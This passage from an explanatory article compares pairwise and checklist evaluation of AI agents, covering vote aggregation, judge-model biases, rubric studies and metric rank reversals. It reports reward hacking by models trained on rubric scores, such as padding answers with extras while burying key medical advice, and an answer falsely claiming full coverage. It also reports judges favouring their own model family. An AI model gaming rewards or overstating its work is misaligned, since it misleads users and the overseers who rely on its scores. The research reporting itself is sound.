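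The same loss occurs when an agent makes rare but serious mistakes. In experiments reported in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025), average scores could underrate strong models that made such mistakes, and pairwise comparison was better at identifying those models. This makes sense because a serious mistake lowers an average a lot but loses only one comparison. Someone who has delegated a booking may prefer the average, since they have to live with the mistake.

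### Pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when users disagree and every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry score ranks options by their average win rate against the others. This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the more rivals each voter places below it. The rankings match because the fitted model must reproduce each option's total wins. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against every opponent, so it must also have more wins.

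To see how this differs from mean utility, suppose 60% of users have the preferences of the traveller from the previous section, 40% have those of the friend, and each user always picks the hotel with the higher utility for them.

| | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel C | Hotel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Win rate, all four hotels | 40% | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate without hotel D | 60% | 40% | 50% | – |
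| Win rate without hotel C | 30% | 40% | – | 80% |

Hotel B has the second-highest mean utility but ties for last place on win rate. The majority ranks it last, and the comparisons don't record how much the minority likes it.

The last two rows show that the score also depends on which other options are in the comparison. Hotel A ranks above hotel B when the third option is hotel C, but below it when the third option is hotel D, even though 60% of users prefer A to B in both cases. Every user prefers D to A, which lowers A's win rate, while the users who prefer B to A also prefer B to D. An agent can therefore rise or fall on a leaderboard because someone else released a new agent.

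Even against a fixed set of competitors, the score doesn't measure absolute satisfaction. If every hotel's utility fell by 0.3 for every user, all the comparisons would come out the same. If a traveller needs a non-smoking room and both agents book smoking rooms, the judge still has to pick one, and the agent that booked it gets a win for a room the traveller can't use. An evaluator can avoid this by checking the hard constraints first, or by also asking whether either result is acceptable.

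### How much utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put limits on the loss. They define distortion as the highest mean utility that any option offers, divided by the mean utility of the option the voting rule picks, in the worst case over all possible populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

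probability of choosing x over y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how reliably users choose the option they value more. With β = 5, they choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, but choose an option that is better by 0.1 in only 62%. Because stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, votes carry some information about intensity. They carry little information about differences between very strong preferences, because users already choose the better option almost every time.

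For example, suppose 20% of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. With β = 5, the minority votes for A 99.3% of the time and the majority votes for it 37.8% of the time. A therefore wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or about 50%, of its comparisons, so it looks no better than the other options even though its mean utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

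Gölz and colleagues use a population of this kind to prove that, if each user gives one comparison and there are many options, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 for β = 5. The Borda count, and so the Bradley-Terry ranking, can have higher distortion, but never more than the square of this number, or about 6.4. A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the distortion of about 2.5. It picks options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats the mixture on average, which makes it less convenient for a leaderboard that needs a single order.

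These limits assume that the evaluator draws the two options in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues warn that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that the loss has no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs. All of these results describe worst cases for artificial populations and don't estimate what Arena's users lose.

### Length, style and position

Judges may also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to the user's wishes, such as its length, formatting or being shown first. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict on the school texts changed with their order, the model favoured whichever text came first 97% of the time.

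The usual correction for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues compared this with assigning the order at random. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, showing both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo it slightly increased them, because most of that judge's preferences disappeared once the order was balanced. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

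For length and style, evaluators add a term to the Bradley-Terry model. With length it becomes

ln odds(i over j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + g × (1 if i's answer is longer, −1 if j's is)

and the evaluator estimates g together with the strengths. Suppose agent P's 70 wins out of 100 consist of 60 wins in the 80 comparisons where its answer was longer and 10 wins in the 20 where it was shorter. The log odds are ln(60/20) = 1.10 in the first group and ln(10/10) = 0 in the second. So sP − sQ + g = 1.10 and sP − sQ − g = 0, which makes both P's lead and g equal to 0.55. P's lead falls from 147 to 95 points, and at equal length it would win 63% of the time. Arena's "style control" extends the model in a similar way.

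Correcting for length can matter more than how the models are paired. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, ranks models by how often they beat one baseline model. Xu and colleagues tried each of 20 models as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever baseline was used. Having every model play every other raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 81.4% to 85.4%. Correcting AlpacaEval for length alone raised it to 95.0%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. The comparison favours the length correction, however, because the Arena ranking they used had been corrected for style.

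The correction also assumes that length has no value of its own. If users vote for longer answers because they want the extra detail, correcting for length removes part of what they care about from the score. It's impossible to tell from the votes alone whether users want detail or are merely impressed by length, because both kinds of user choose the longer answer.

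## Do checklists or pairwise judgments come closer to human judgment?

A checklist defines a good result as one that meets the listed criteria, while pairwise judgment defines it as one that judges prefer. Because the two methods define quality differently, a disagreement between them about an agent doesn't show that either is wrong. A fair comparison needs a standard that is independent of both.

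*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) discusses three substitutes for such a yardstick. The first is agreement between raters, which shows that a method is consistent, but raters can agree because they all respond to the same superficial feature, such as length. The second is an outside outcome, such as whether the side that filed a legal brief won, but a strong brief can lose on bad facts. (For an agent, the outcome might be whether users are satisfied afterwards, which is not the same as whether the agent completed the task.) The third, which the paper uses, is to deliberately build differences in quality into the results and see which method detects them.

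### A test with lawyers

The test uses 30 legal tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting an email to a client about a merger. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria and deductions for faults such as invented facts. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance, with all six at the same level in each answer. It wrote 50 answers per level for each task, so the results don't depend on a few unrepresentative answers.

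The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated methods between tasks, so nobody judged the same task both ways. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 scores per level and 17 comparisons per pair of levels in every task.

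Yang and colleagues then ranked the three levels within each task, once by average rubric score and once by Bradley-Terry strength. They compared each ranking with the intended order using rank correlation, which averages 0 for a random order and is −1 for the reverse order. They also had GPT-5.4 repeat the lawyers' work.

| | Lawyers, comparing | Lawyers, with rubrics | GPT-5.4, comparing | GPT-5.4, with rubrics |
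|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.421 | −0.250 |
| Tasks with "good" above "intermediate" | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "good" | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order much better than checklists did, both for people and for the judge model. The gap was even larger for a smaller judge, GPT-5.4-mini. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-5.4-mini also agreed with the lawyers' rankings more closely than GPT-5.4 did, with a correlation of 0.611 against 0.375.

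Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes each, versus 4.74 minutes for each rubric score. At that rate, comparing every pair among three answers takes about 6 minutes, while scoring all three takes about 14. But six answers make 15 pairs, which take about 29 minutes to compare, roughly as long as scoring all six. With more than six answers, comparisons save time only if the evaluator skips some pairs.

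### Why the gap looks so large

The two correlations make the difference look bigger than it is for any single judgment. With three items and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in an otherwise correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

Pooling many lawyers' judgments further widens the gap between pairwise comparisons and rubric scores. Individual comparisons favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time and individual lawyers' rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, a difference of 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). If 17 independent votes are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with only 64% if each vote is right 54.2% of the time. The advantage of comparisons is therefore much larger in the final rankings than in single judgments, and an evaluator who can collect only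 one judgment per result should expect the smaller advantage.

The intended order may also be wrong for many pairs of answers. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels. It preferred "excellent" to "good" in 69 of 100 pairs, and "good" to "intermediate" in 67 of 100. Either the judge made many mistakes or the instructions often failed to produce a better answer. The check was itself a pairwise comparison, so it showed that comparisons can tell the levels apart, but not that a good rubric should. (A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience also reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic.)

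The instructions varied depth and nuance, but the rubrics may have measured something else, since they award points for particular elements of structure, style and substance. If all three answers mention the required clauses, a subtler discussion of them gets no extra points. With rubrics, GPT-5.4 put "excellent" above "good" in only 7 of 30 tasks, whereas random errors would have given about 15. The "excellent" answers may really have met fewer of the criteria, perhaps because they used their words on other things. The lawyers' rubric scores also had a much higher correlation on litigation tasks (0.429) than on transactional ones (−0.094). Yang and colleagues accept that other rubrics might have done better.

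A checklist should suit user wishes better than it suits legal work. A traveller can say what they want, and anyone can check whether a hotel has a gym. Lawyers can judge a memo without knowing the client because they share professional standards, but a stranger comparing two hotels can't know that the traveller gives quiet half the weight unless someone tells them.

The legal answers also contained no deliberate trade-offs. An "excellent" answer was meant to be better than a "good" one on all six qualities, so no lawyer had to decide whether extra depth was worth a loss of precision. *JudgmentBench* therefore tests how well the methods detect general quality but provides little evidence about how they handle conflicting preferences. Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics could do better on answers with mixed strengths.

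### Comparisons misled by style

Another experiment with deliberately introduced differences favours scoring answers separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that should not matter would change judge models' preferences. After recording which of two answers a judge preferred, they rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts unchanged. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it rated each answer separately from 1 to 7.

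The judges also rarely declared ties. On prompts with simple formatting rules, the researchers used code to confirm that two answers followed all the rules. The judges gave such answers the same rating 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A judge that has to choose between two equally good hotels may do so based on how confidently each agent described its choice.

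Even when one answer was worse, assertive wording misled direct comparisons more than separate ratings. After the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, direct comparisons picked the correct answer much less often, especially when the other answer broke only one or two of the three rules. The accuracy of separate ratings hardly changed. In a further test, three low-ranked models climbed a pairwise leaderboard after the researchers made their answers more assertive.

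The 35% and 9% results are less decisive than they look. The four judges were open models that are now old, and they gave overall ratings instead of working through a checklist. The flips also measure how often a judge departs from its own earlier verdict, not from a person's. But the experiment raises a doubt about the legal study. The "excellent" texts may have had a recognisable style, and judges who compared texts directly could have picked up on it without weighing the substance. Yang and colleagues could not rule this out.

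### Agreement with travel experts

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to the hotel example because it scores travel plans with a checklist. A plan must first pass checks of format and common sense, such as visiting attractions during opening hours. It then earns further credit from a weighted sum of soft criteria, such as sensible pacing, and the user's own preferences. To set the weights, the researchers asked 203 travel experts to compare 1,468 pairs of plans, with three experts judging each pair, and searched for the weights that best reproduced the majority's choices.

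On pairs not used for fitting, the checklist agreed with the majority of three experts 60.75% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time. This 11-point gap probably understates how far the checklist is from an expert, because the majority's judgment is steadier than a single expert's and so easier to match. The experts disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the pairs, which limits how well any method that ignores who is travelling can match them. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in taste rather than error.

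The 60.75% result is hard to judge without knowing how much agreement chance would produce. The experts' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.54. That kappa and their 71.69% raw agreement imply that they would agree by chance on about 38% of pairs, so they probably had a third option, such as a tie. Agreement also depends on the material. The rubrics for Tencent's search engine Yuanbao matched people on 79% of pairs.

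Judge models did no better than the checklist here. With Gemini 2.5 Pro assessing the items that code can't check, the checklist reached 62.62% accuracy, compared with 58.77% when the same model compared the two plans directly. This lead of about four points is small, since the checklist's accuracy varied by almost three points (one standard deviation) between subsets of the data. The checklist also had an advantage over the judge model because its weights were fitted to these experts' choices.

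When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each plan a separate overall rating, it scored 62.35% with ties excluded and 53.05% with ties included. Including ties lowered GPT-4o's score from 53.05% to 36.15%. Tripathi and colleagues treat frequent ties as a strength because the answers in their study were equally good, but with these plans a tie often meant the judge had missed a difference the experts could see.

### The author of the checklist matters

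*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge model's accuracy depends on who writes the criteria. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, chosen because they are easy to misjudge. In many pairs, the worse answer is better formatted, more confident, or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. Human annotators wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. The table shows how often judge models picked the answer that people preferred.

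| Judge model | No rubric | Rubric written by the model | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges tested were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. How the judge applied the rubric mattered less. With Gemini 3 Flash, three procedures for using the human rubrics gave accuracies of 80.6%, 83.0% and 85.3%.

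The models' main problem was choosing criteria. Depending on the method, their rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the criteria that people had listed, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing on the human list. Generating more rubrics did not help, but with just two randomly chosen human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%.

Model-written criteria did especially badly when a request could not be fully met. One user asked for code that would convert every database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to include a statement that this was unrealistic and a description of which queries it covered. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries, so the judge rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything. An agent that tells the traveller there is no quiet hotel near the station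 could lose points in the same way.

Even a good rubric doesn't prevent every error. In one case, the human rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer was incomplete but still chose it for its better explanation, in effect treating a hard constraint as a soft preference.

Human-written checklists did well in this study and poorly in the legal one, which may be because the answers differed in different ways. Many of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues chose contain an answer that looks impressive but breaks a requirement on the checklist. The legal answers mostly differed in how deeply they treated the same subject. So a checklist is likely to match people's judgment when someone can write down in advance what separates a good result from a bad one, and comparisons are likely to do better when they can't. Most of the hotel wishes can be written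 down in advance, although the checklist still needs the right weights.

### Combining the two methods

An evaluator can also give judges a checklist and then ask them which result is better. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics this way, to guide comparisons rather than produce scores. Judges can then consider each preference without adding up points.

Results for judge models are mixed. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that judge models of every size agreed with people's preferences more often when they used rubrics than when they gave direct ratings, and that small models gained most. But *CriterAlign* (2026) reports that scoring two pieces of code separately with a rubric and comparing the totals can predict people's choices less well than using a strong judge without a rubric. It instead adapts the rubric to compare the two pieces directly.

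*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of using a rubric to compare answers. The judge either read the whole rubric and picked an answer, or scored both answers on each criterion before picking. Neither method was consistently better. Scoring first changed agreement with people by between −1.9 and +2.7 points, depending on the rubric and the judge.

Roy and colleagues mainly study how to learn the criteria from people's choices. They begin with 1,000 pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer people preferred. For each pair, a model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the answers differ. The researchers merge similar criteria over several rounds and keep about 20. At first they favoured criteria that often distinguished two answers, and judges using these agreed with people on 65.0% of new pairs. But some criteria, such as length, can distinguish many pairs without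 predicting preferences, since the longer answer may win only about half the time. When the researchers kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, agreement rose to 68.6%. Five earlier methods of producing rubrics reached between 67.5% and 68.7%, so this correction mostly brought the new method level with them. *OpenRubrics* (2025) applies a similar filter, discarding rubrics that don't lead to the answer people chose.

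A rubric that predicts choices can still be easy to cheat. Roy and colleagues had a model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. With the first version of the rubric, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0%, but judges using the rewritten rubric agreed with people on only 64.9% of pairs. With the version that reached 68.6% agreement, 43.2% of the attempts succeeded. The two headline improvements therefore came from different versions of the rubric.

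All of these rubrics pool many people's choices, so they describe a typical user. An evaluator could fit a checklist to one traveller by keeping the four wishes and using comparisons to find their weights. Suppose earlier users' choices suggest a ratio of 2:2:1 for the station, the price and the gym, and only the share q for quiet is unknown. If the traveller prefers agent C's hotel to agent B's, q must be above the 40% threshold found earlier, which puts agent A's hotel first, so this one choice establishes the order A, C, B.

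This is far less than the 60 to 80 observations that Dawes's rule would require to fit all the weights from scratch, but it assumes that the borrowed ratio is right and that the traveller chose without error. A second question can test these assumptions. If the traveller also prefers agent C's hotel to agent A's, no value of q fits both answers, so the evaluator knows that the traveller made a mistake, that the ratio is wrong for them, or that a weighted sum is the wrong rule.

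### Training on a checklist

Developers also train models with checklist scores as the reward, which reinforces any answer that raises the score, whether or not people would like it. Two experiments from 2026 used judge models instead of people to evaluate the results of this training, so they provide only indirect evidence about human judgment.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results. After training, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had written to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. Two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 66%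 of pairs and the other in 94%.

The trained model wrote answers about four times as long as before. When told only that a baby had a fever, it produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. The researchers traced this to the weighted sum. They edited answers the model gave before any training and found that naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore make up for a missing decision with easy extras.

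Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' score. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. With rewritten groups that also listed disqualifying faults, the model scored 35.0 on the detailed rubrics and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. That was better than the weighted sum on both, but still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

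A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem either. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak and a strong judge. With the weak judge, many of the gains were false. By the end of medical training, a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. But even after training with the strong judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, likewise found that some parts of a rubric score fall while the total rises.

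The judges preferred the shorter medical answers, so judge models' usual bias toward long answers can't explain those results. But their verdicts varied widely in other fields. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, both judges almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing, so training on a checklist does not always make answers worse. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Only human comparisons could show which judge was right.

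## Does the choice of metric change which agents look aligned?

In the hotel example, changing either the combination rule or the weights could change the winner. Real agents might differ so much that the metric hardly affects their ranking, or so little that the metric determines it. The easiest way to find out is to score the same runs with several metrics and look for rank reversals, where two agents swap order when only the metric changes.

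### Four metrics for the same runs

*ACCORD*, published in August 2026, has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. Its simulated users have hard, soft, unachievable and triggered preferences. An agent can take up to 50 steps and exchange 20 messages with the user. Four metrics describe each run:

task completion = 1 if the agent produced a result in time, otherwise 0

outcome score = average degree of satisfaction over the user's preferences (0 if the result misses the goal)

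task score = task completion × outcome score

perfect outcome = 1 if the agent produced a result that fully satisfies every preference, otherwise 0

The published outcome score is an average over completed runs only, while the task score counts an unfinished run as 0. With a standard prompt, the five models scored as follows:

| Test | Model | Completed | Outcome score | Task score | Perfect outcomes |
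|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 0.764 | 0.711 | 25.7% |
| Shopping | GPT-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.700 | 0.665 | 25.0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.0% | 0.688 | 0.640 | 20.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4.1 | 91.3% | 0.675 | 0.619 | 15.7% |
| Shopping | Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 0.644 | 0.464 | 17.0% |
| Travel | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 0.810 | 0.810 | 21.0% |
| Travel | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100.0% | 0.802 | 0.802 | 13.0% |
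| Travel | GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 0.664 | 0.650 | 6.0% |
| Travel | GPT-4.1 | 91.0% | 0.692 | 0.630 | 6.0% |
| Travel | Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 0.609 | 0.583 | 4.3% |

Two pairs of agents switch order depending on which of the three quality metrics is used. In travel, GPT-4.1 leads GPT-5.1 on outcome score but trails on task score, because it left more trips unfinished. In shopping, Llama 3.1 70B has more perfect outcomes than GPT-4.1 but a much lower task score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first on all three metrics in both tests.

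Most of the gaps behind these reversals are too small to trust. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 16% is about 5 percentage points, so Llama's lead of 1.3 points in perfect outcomes is well within sampling error. Its deficit of 0.155 in task score is more reliable, because the 95% margin of error for independent runs would be about 0.14 even if every task score were 0 or 1, the widest possible spread. So in shopping, the evidence supports GPT-4.1's higher task score but not Llama's higher rate of perfect outcomes.

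The two models in the travel reversal are probably close to tied. The paper doesn't give the spread of scores, but if the scores of completed trips have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin is about 0.06 for outcome scores and 0.07 for task scores, larger than the gaps of 0.028 and 0.020. Both rankings also flipped under a second prompt, which made the agents decide at each step whether they were unsure of the user's wishes and ask if they were. With that prompt, GPT-5.1 led on outcome score, 0.696 to 0.678, and trailed on task score, 0.633 to 0.651.

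The number of runs behind each average is also unclear. The description of the experiments says there was one run per scenario, but the caption of the main results says there were three. A rate from 100 single runs would be a whole percentage, and GPT-4.1's 15.7% isn't, so at least some of the figures must average several runs. Even with 300 independent runs, the difference in perfect outcomes would have a standard error of 3 percentage points, and repeated runs of the same scenario provide less information than independent ones.

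The choice of metric matters more when an agent fails to finish. With the second prompt, Llama completed 56% of its shopping scenarios, down from 72%, because it used up its messages asking questions. Its outcome score rose from 0.644 to 0.703, while its task score fell from 0.464 to 0.394. Someone who looked only at the outcome score would conclude that the prompt had helped, but that score averages only completed runs, so an agent can raise it by abandoning the scenarios it finds hardest.

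How the evaluator groups preferences also matters. In the travel test, GPT-4.1 scored higher than GPT-5.1 on hard preferences (0.723 vs. 0.679) but lower on the other three kinds. Weighting the four scores by how common each kind is gives GPT-5.1 about 0.64 and GPT-4.1 about 0.63, which reverses their ranking by published outcome score. The rankings may differ partly because *ACCORD* averages within each booking before averaging over the trip.

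### How partial credit flatters

All five models scored higher on soft travel preferences than on hard ones when the user did not mention the preference at first. Much of the difference comes from the partial credit for unmet soft preferences, which is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the agents were better at meeting soft preferences.

Suppose an unmet soft preference scores 0.5 on average. If an agent meets a share m of the soft preferences, its score is s = m + 0.5 × (1 − m), so m = 2s − 1. The last column is therefore an estimate, not a published result.

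| Model | Hard preferences met | Soft preference score | Soft preferences met (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 0.93 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87% | 0.95 | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 0.80 | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 0.78 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66% | 0.78 | 55% |

On this estimate, every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 met a smaller share of soft preferences than of hard ones. This result depends on the assumption that the average credit for an unmet preference is 0.5. At 0.3, only GPT-4.1 would do worse on soft preferences, and at 0.7, all five models would.

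The partial credit is a reasonable measure of how content the user is but a misleading measure of skill, because an agent that ignored every soft preference would still score about 0.5 on them. It also narrows the gaps between agents. About a fifth of the travel preferences are soft, so on the same assumption the partial credit adds about 0.04 to GPT-4.1's average and 0.01 to DeepSeek-V3.2's.

### Satisfied customers, failed tasks

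All the metrics in ACCORD compare the result with the same list of preferences. Rankings can change more when the metrics measure different things. Developers often choose between two versions of an agent by having simulated users talk to both, asking a judge model to score the conversations, and releasing the higher-scoring version. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examined whether this procedure picks the version that completes more tasks.

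The study tested 14 models from six providers, most of them at two randomness settings, and counted each of the 25 resulting configurations as a separate agent. The agents handled retail and airline customer service in about 3,700 conversations. A largely automatic check of the final database determined whether each task succeeded. One judge model played a supervisor who could see the customer's goal and everything the agent did in the database, and another played a shopper who saw only the conversation. Three people who did not know the outcomes rated a separate sample of 150 conversations. A rating of at least 5 out of 7 counted as satisfied.

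| Rater | Tasks that failed, all conversations | Tasks that failed, satisfied conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Model as shopper | 40.2% | 32.7% |
| Model as supervisor | 40.2% | 20.0% |

In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, people's satisfaction was a very poor predictor of whether the task had succeeded. The correlation was −0.147 across 150 conversations, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so a strong positive link is very unlikely. Ratings of clarity, respect, helpfulness and willingness to return were no better. The supervisor's rating was a better predictor, probably because it was based partly on what the agent had done.

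In one test, researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, one of which they deliberately broke by cutting off every conversation after six steps. That version completed no tasks, yet people gave it an average rating of 4.64, the second highest of the 12. Each of its messages read like good service, and the raters could not tell that the order had never changed.

The human ratings seem to come from these 12 configurations of one model, four of them badly broken, so the result may not carry over to a typical mix of agents. The raters were also reading someone else's conversation. A customer who later found that no refund had arrived would presumably revise their opinion. In a separate set of tutoring conversations, 12 of the 31 that users rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer. Without the failure rate for all the conversations, we can't tell whether the ratings were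 informative.

A metric that is a poor guide to single conversations can still rank agents, because averaging removes much of the noise. Even so, some agents with very different success rates got similar average satisfaction scores. One configuration of Qwen3-32B succeeded on 37% of tasks and got an average of 5.60 from the model playing a shopper, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 77% and got 5.56.

The supervisor's ranking of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success. Most of this agreement comes from pairs of agents with very different success rates. The supervisor preferred the less successful agent in 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 points, but in 31% of closer pairs (95% interval 12% to 50%). Developers most need the procedure for comparing two versions of the same product, and it is least reliable there because the versions are likely to have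 similar success rates.

The 31% probably overstates the judge's errors, though. The standard error of an agent's success rate was 3 to 6 points, so the order by task success could be wrong in many close pairs. Averaging four judge models did not help. Only leaving a pair unranked when its scores were too close did, and it cut the error to about 15% on the remaining pairs.

Bodhwani and colleagues also found that judge models favour their own family. Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap was 0.75 points wider on the seven-point scale than it was for other agents. This matters for ACCORD's shopping test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the highest-scoring agent and the judge that checked the purchases. The travel test uses fixed rules for checking, and Claude's outcome score there is only 0.008 higher than DeepSeek's.

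### What happens when only the weights change?

Three other studies from 2026 kept the outputs fixed and changed how the evaluator combined the metrics. To compare the rankings, they use Kendall's tau, which is

tau = 1 − 2 × (pairs in a different order ÷ all pairs)

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

The most stable ranking is in *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that require looking up data with software tools. The overall score is a plain average of nine metrics, such as whether the model picked the right tools, avoided repeated steps and gave a correct answer. The researchers tried dropping each metric in turn, averaging by group of metrics, and replacing the average with the median. Tau never fell below 0.974, so at most one of the 78 pairs of models changed places.

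The ranking hardly changes because most of the metrics give high scores to the same models and the scores are far apart, from 0.412 to 0.788. The two efficiency metrics are an exception. Qwen-3.5-9B, the weakest model overall, would rank first if only efficiency counted. It has a perfect score on both metrics because it seldom uses its tools and so has few chances to waste a step.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, found more change in the ranking. They had ten agents write financial research reports, then checked those reports against questions that expert reports on similar subjects address. "Consensus" questions appear in most expert reports, while "differentiating" questions appear in fewer but call for deeper analysis and normally count double. The table shows how other weights change the ranking of the ten agents, which form 45 pairs.

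| Consensus : differentiating | Tau with the main ranking | Pairs that swap | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.96 | 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.73 | 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Differentiating only | 0.87 | 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Consensus only | 0.60 | 9 | GLM-5.3 |

Claude also stays first if each question's weight is proportional, or inversely proportional, to the number of expert reports that address it. It loses the lead only when differentiating questions have zero weight, and then by 67.1 to 67.4. When Wang and colleagues resampled the tasks, GLM-5.3 came first on consensus questions in 39% of samples, Doubao in 34% and Claude in 21%, so the data do not show which is best on those questions. Many of the other swaps probably also involve near-ties, since the agents in third to seventh place are within 1.5 points of each other.

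The choice of questions had a larger effect than most of the reweighting. Keeping only the questions found in one randomly chosen expert report per research type changed the leader in 24% of draws, while keeping the same number of questions chosen at random changed it in only 7%. With three expert reports per type, the leader never changed. Writing a checklist from a single example is therefore riskier than getting the weights somewhat wrong.

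A third study, *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used classifiers instead of agents. In the JF-ICR test, four models read 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors and judged how firmly each company was committing itself. The researchers ranked the models with Bradley-Terry, the Borda count and Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that settles the largest majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. With all five of their accuracy metrics, Bradley-Terry put Qwen third and Gemini fourth, while the other two methods put Gemini third.

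Chang and colleagues trace this to two weak metrics. One gives credit for near misses, so a model that always picks the most common label scores 0.91. The other depends on a class with only two examples. Without these two metrics, the three methods agree. But in their own results, dropping either of two sound metrics also restores agreement, this time with Qwen third. A simpler explanation may be that almost any change can reorder Gemini and Qwen, because they differ by 1.2 points in accuracy, with a 95% interval from −5 to 7 points.

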